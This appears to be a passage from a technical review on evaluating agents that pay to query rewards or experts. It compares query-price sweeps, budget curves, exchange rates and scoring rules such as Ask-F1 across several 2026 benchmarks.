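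A test in which the rewards never change therefore favours agents that stop checking, even if they will later be used where rewards do change. Lowering the query penalty reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since any positive penalty counts against checks that find nothing. To find out whether checking is worthwhile, an evaluator has to change the rewards during the test at roughly the rate expected in use. Merlis and colleagues leave changing environments to future work. Danesh and colleagues do the same, and note that real query costs may vary with time and context.

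### Sweeping over prices

If nobody knows the right charge for a query, an evaluator can report results at several, for example by keeping each agent's behaviour fixed and recalculating only its score. Lei and colleagues do this for 20 language models, varying the penalty for a needless refusal from 0 to 64, where a correct answer earns 1. The ranking hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, but changed noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16. Low penalties favoured cautious models, and high penalties favoured models that attempted more questions. A refusal isn't a query, so these thresholds don't carry over to reward oracles, but the analysis shows when a precise value matters. A user who thinks the right penalty is between 1 and 3 would get almost the same ranking anywhere in that range.

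The other way is to retune each method for every price. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, did this with forecasts made from weather data recorded in Jena. Their system can use its own forecast, or pay for an expert's forecast and correct it. The score is squared error plus fees. They tested eight methods at six prices, the highest 50 times the lowest.

The paper's own method had the lowest cost at every price, though the share of rounds in which it bought a forecast fell from 96 per cent to 0.1 per cent as the price rose. At the lowest price, second place went to a linear method that shares one model across experts. A version of Thompson sampling came second at the next two prices, and a neural network at the two after that. At the highest price, these three tied at 4.182, just behind the paper's method at 4.174, presumably because the methods were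 buying almost no forecasts.

A sweep with retuning shows how well a method can adapt to a known price, but not what happens when the agent has been tuned for the wrong one. In the two-action problem, retuning the alternate-then-commit rule would give about 380, 115 and 20 queries at prices of 0.1, 1 and 4. An agent tuned for a price of 0.1 would therefore make about 19 times as many queries as it should if the true price were 4.

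When the price is unknown, each agent's largest gap behind the winner also matters. Among the original four agents at the three prices, the 100-query agent is never more than 90 behind, while the agent that never asks is up to 418 behind and the 400-query agent up to 1,142. Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing heuristic is similarly robust to changes in price.

### When an average over prices hides the differences

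Danesh and colleagues combine their results at six values of the query penalty α into one number, the area under the curve of return against α. For an agent that behaves the same way at every α, this area gives little more information than the return at a single α. Such an agent's return is linear in α, because it makes the same queries each time and the penalty for each query rises linearly with α. The area under a straight line over a fixed range depends only on the line's height at the midpoint. With α running from 1/6 to 1 in equal steps, ranking these agents by area is the same as ranking them by return at α = 7/12.

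In the two-action problem, the area over prices from 0 to 4 gives the same ranking as a price of 2, so the 100-query agent wins. The 400-query agent is the better choice when the query price is very low, which an operator could learn from a list of the price range in which each agent wins, but not from the area alone.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks, using the same scoring rule throughout. The ranking depends heavily on the problem, and no method was best in more than three environments. Handing over control at random, with a probability tuned in a simulated version of the test, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

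### Curves over budgets

An evaluator can also plot the lowest regret achievable with each budget. For the original four agents, regret is 500 for budgets below 100, falls to 162 at 100 and to 42 at 400, then stays flat. The fifth agent adds a step down to 130 at a budget of 200. Unlike a sweep over per-query charges, this curve shows an agent that is best only under a hard budget.

Such curves suit methods that take the budget as an input. In *SynAct* (2026), an expert can review a fixed number of a language-model agent's decisions during training and write reusable rules from them. The agent then works without the expert. The designers must choose which decisions the expert reviews, and a curve over budgets would show how much each further review improves the agent. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of curve to find how many labels each strategy needed to reach a fixed level of return.

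If two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on the budget. Comparing the areas under the curves would pick one winner, but it gives every budget in the plotted range the same weight, so extending the range could change the winner. Zellinger and Thomson add that the areas aren't comparable if the ranges don't overlap, for example if one method was tested with 100 to 200 queries and another with 400 to 800.

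### Stating an exchange rate

Zellinger and Thomson argue that a buyer needs more than a list of undominated systems to choose one, and should put a dollar value on each kind of cost. For a reward oracle, the query price c is the cost of one query divided by the value of one unit of reward. If a rating costs 50 cents and a successful round is worth 20 cents, c is 2.5 and the 100-query agent wins. If a successful round is worth 10 cents, c is 5 and the agent that never queries wins.

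These values can be hard to estimate. For an error in medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. Their formula gives $333, but elsewhere they put the figure at about $1,000. They recommend calculating the best system for a range of values, since the same system is often best across the range. In the two-action problem, a threefold error wouldn't matter between 1 and 3, but it would between 0.2 and 0.6.

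Some scores contain an implicit exchange rate between performance and cost. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) evaluates agents that can consult a stronger language model. On a set of software-repair tasks, the weaker model alone solved 18 per cent for $11.48 and the stronger one alone solved 62 per cent for $45.90. ARIA, an agent that chose when to consult the stronger model, solved 48 per cent for $22.09. Its "excess recovery" is the share of the performance gap it closed, 0.68, minus the share of the cost gap it spent, 0.31, which gives 0.37. Subtracting these shares equates 44 percentage points with $34.42, or about 78 cents per point, only because those are the differences between the two models.

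The rate therefore depends on the choice of reference agents. In the two-action problem, suppose one reference is the agent that never asks. If the other is the 400-query agent, the rate is 1.15 per query and the 100-query agent has the highest excess recovery. If the other is the 1,600-query agent, the rate falls to 0.26 and the 400-query agent has the highest excess recovery. *Ask Your Advisor* also reports success and cost separately, so readers can apply their own rate.

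*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalises unnecessary questions differently. Each of its programming and database tasks has three to five missing pieces of information that the agent must ask about. The score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of these gaps that the agent's questions uncover, with precision, the share of its questions that are useful. If it uses the harmonic mean, as F1 scores normally do, an agent that uncovers all the gaps in a four-gap task with four questions scores 1. Four additional useless questions lower the score to 0.67, and another four lower it to 0.5, so each useless question lowers the score by less than the one before. Ask-F1 discourages asking about everything, but its penalty doesn't correspond to any fixed price for a person's time.

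### What an evaluator needs to record

In YRC-Bench, a query hands control to an expert. In Montreuil and colleagues' system, a query returns a forecast, and the system reveals the true outcome in every round at no charge. Neither benchmark tests an agent that is charged for seeing its reward. The Monitored MDP benchmarks do let an agent query its true reward, but their main comparisons leave out the queries made during training.

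To score those agents under all three formulations, an evaluator would need the regret and the number of queries from each training run. The averages are enough to calculate a fixed agent's cost-inclusive regret at any price per query. For a hard budget, the evaluator also has to report the largest number of queries in any run, because an agent that averages 200 queries might make exactly 200 every time, or 100 in most runs and 400 in the rest.
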